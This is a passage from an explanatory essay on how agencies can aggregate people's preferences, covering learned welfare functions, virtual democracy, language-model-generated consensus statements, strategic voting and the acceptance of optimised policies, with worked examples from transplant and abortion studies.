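The agency can use the same learned weights in every row. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) also separates learning preferences, which it treats as a statistical problem, from combining them, which it treats as a normative choice. *Optimal Voting* (2026) applies the same family of welfare functions to elections, judging voting rules by the average welfare they produce instead of by total utility alone.

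### Learning a welfare function from decisions

An agency could also try to learn the welfare function. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) infers it from a policymaker's past decisions, assuming it is a power mean like the one used earlier for portfolios. Suppose one option gives two people utilities of 3 and 0, and another gives each of them 1. A policymaker who wants the highest total picks the first, and one who cares most about the worse-off person picks the second. If both people have equal weight, choosing the second implies that the exponent p is below about 0.63.

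Pardeshi and colleagues prove that if the agency knows how much each person counts, the number of comparisons needed grows only with log d, where d is the number of people. If the agency also has to learn how much each person counts, the number grows like d log d. Random mistakes multiply the requirement by 1/(1 − 2ρ)², where ρ is the share of wrong answers, so a policymaker who errs a quarter of the time must supply about four times as many comparisons.

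They tested the method with a simulated policymaker and the utility functions of 18 people involved in a food donation service. More data and less noise brought the estimates closer to the true weights. The exponent p was harder to recover when it was negative, probably because changing it then affects fewer choices. This is a drawback for an agency that wants to know exactly how much priority officials give the worst-off.

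The method takes each person's utilities as given and comparable, so it doesn't answer the objection to Harsanyi. In addition, a good fit to past decisions shows only how much weight officials have given to different people. If officials neglected a minority, an agency that imitates them will neglect it too.

### Keeping people's preferences separate

An agency can use each person's learned model to vote on their behalf instead of merging the utility functions. Researchers call this *virtual democracy*, and designers of the food donation service used it with the Borda count. A computer can cast these votes on thousands of policies, so the group doesn't need a short list. The larger set may contain better compromises, but it can also contain more cycles, and any errors in the models carry over to the votes.

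In the robot experiments of Adikari and colleagues, learning a separate reward model for each teacher worked much better than pooling all the teachers' answers or averaging their rewards. The scoring favoured separate models, though, because for each teacher the researchers counted only the policy in the final set that was best for that teacher. A transplant system can't give each committee member a different policy, so the committee still has to choose one.

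### Generating new options for a group

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that doesn't limit people to a fixed list of options or ask them for weights. People express their views in their own words, and a language model then writes new statements and predicts how well each one would represent each person. The paper's example of a fixed list is the 2016 Brexit referendum, where voters could choose only between the status quo and a clean break, although an intermediate option might have had more support.

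The method builds a slate of k statements for n people one statement at a time. At each step, it looks for a statement that suits a group of about n/k people and matches those people to it. If the model's predictions are right, the method guarantees that no group of at least n/k people is ignored. This means that if some statement would give every member of such a group at least a certain level of representation, at least one member gets at least that level from the statement matched to them. The guarantee covers every statement anyone could write, not just those on a list.

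Fish and colleagues collected the views of 100 US residents on abortion policy and produced five statements. They then matched each person in a new sample of 100 to one of the statements, with equal numbers per statement. In the new sample, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and one felt less than well represented. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), also considers statements of different lengths.

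This is good evidence that a computer can find options people recognise as their own, but the output is a set of opinions. A slate can include five opposing statements about abortion without choosing between them, which a law has to do. The method also doesn't check whether a policy is feasible, whereas a simulator does this in policy search.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) looks for a single statement that no group has strong grounds to veto, giving larger groups more veto power. In its simulations, established voting rules applied to only some of the options could choose statements with little common ground, while a language model generated good ones. When the model was poorly tuned to the population, its statements were much worse than those from an algorithm that sampled people and options. A policy search has the same weakness when an agency takes its weights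 from an unrepresentative group of people.

### Strategic answers

People who know how an agency will combine their answers may have a reason to misreport them. In the example with three people, suppose the survival voter claims weights of (1, 0) instead of (0.9, 0.1). The average weight on survival rises from 0.5 to 0.533, the search finds (0.753, 0.659), and the voter's true utility rises from 0.707 to 0.743. The voter can do this without technical skill by choosing the profile with more survival every time.

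The median would stay at 0.5, so they would gain nothing by lying. *Crowdsourcing Societal Tradeoffs* recommends the median partly for this reason, but the protection is hard to extend to several objectives. It also fails if one person can answer under several names, which is a risk for an open online survey like the one on heart allocation.

One person has less influence on an average weight when the group is large. Among 26 people, nobody can move it by more than 1/26, or about 0.04. An organised group could move it much further, and transplant centres with different mixes of patients would have a reason to try.

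Voting on a menu can also give people a reason to misstate their preferences. If the chair of the three-person group breaks ties in favour of A, the access voter does better to vote for B than for C. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under any voting rule that can select any of three or more options, without using chance or letting one person dictate, a voter can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. Whichever voting rule the group uses, whoever writes the menu can still influence the result by choosing which options to include.

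Social pressure can distort people's answers even when they have nothing to gain from the policy. *Safe Collective Expression with Social Assurance Contracts* (2026) reports an experiment by Braghieri, Bursztyn and Fasnacht in which 298 students voted on a controversial question. Attaching names to votes raised abstention from 21.7% to 37.1% and cut support for the controversial position from 43.4% to 22.9%. When students could choose how much agreement was needed before their names appeared, participation and support were close to those in a secret vote. A committee that votes on candidate policies by show of hands may therefore record different preferences than if its members answered the same questions privately.

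### Accepting a policy that nobody voted on

After a vote, people on the losing side can easily see why they lost. The result of a search based on average weights is harder to explain, because the winning policy may be nobody's favourite and people never saw it when they answered the questions. But they had a say in the goal, and someone in a small minority may have more effect on an average than on a majority vote.

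There is little direct evidence on which approach people find easier to accept. Neither the heart study nor the housing study tested this. In the abortion study, each person rated the statement matched to them, so the high ratings don't show whether people would accept a law based on another group's statement.

Agreeing with a result is also different from accepting it. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 181 people, some of whom saw a display of how others had voted after an interview with an AI system. The researchers measured trust in the process, willingness to comply with the decision, understanding of how the group reached it and whether people felt heard, and recorded people's positions on the policies separately. An agency could ask the same questions after a menu vote and after a search, paying particular attention to those who didn't get what they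 wanted.

It could also hold a final vote between the optimised policy and the current one. For heart transplants, the researchers could estimate the vote without asking any more questions, by applying each of the 26 participants' weights to the simulated outcomes and counting how many favour the optimised policy. The mean weights don't give that count, and a policy with the highest average utility can still lose the vote.
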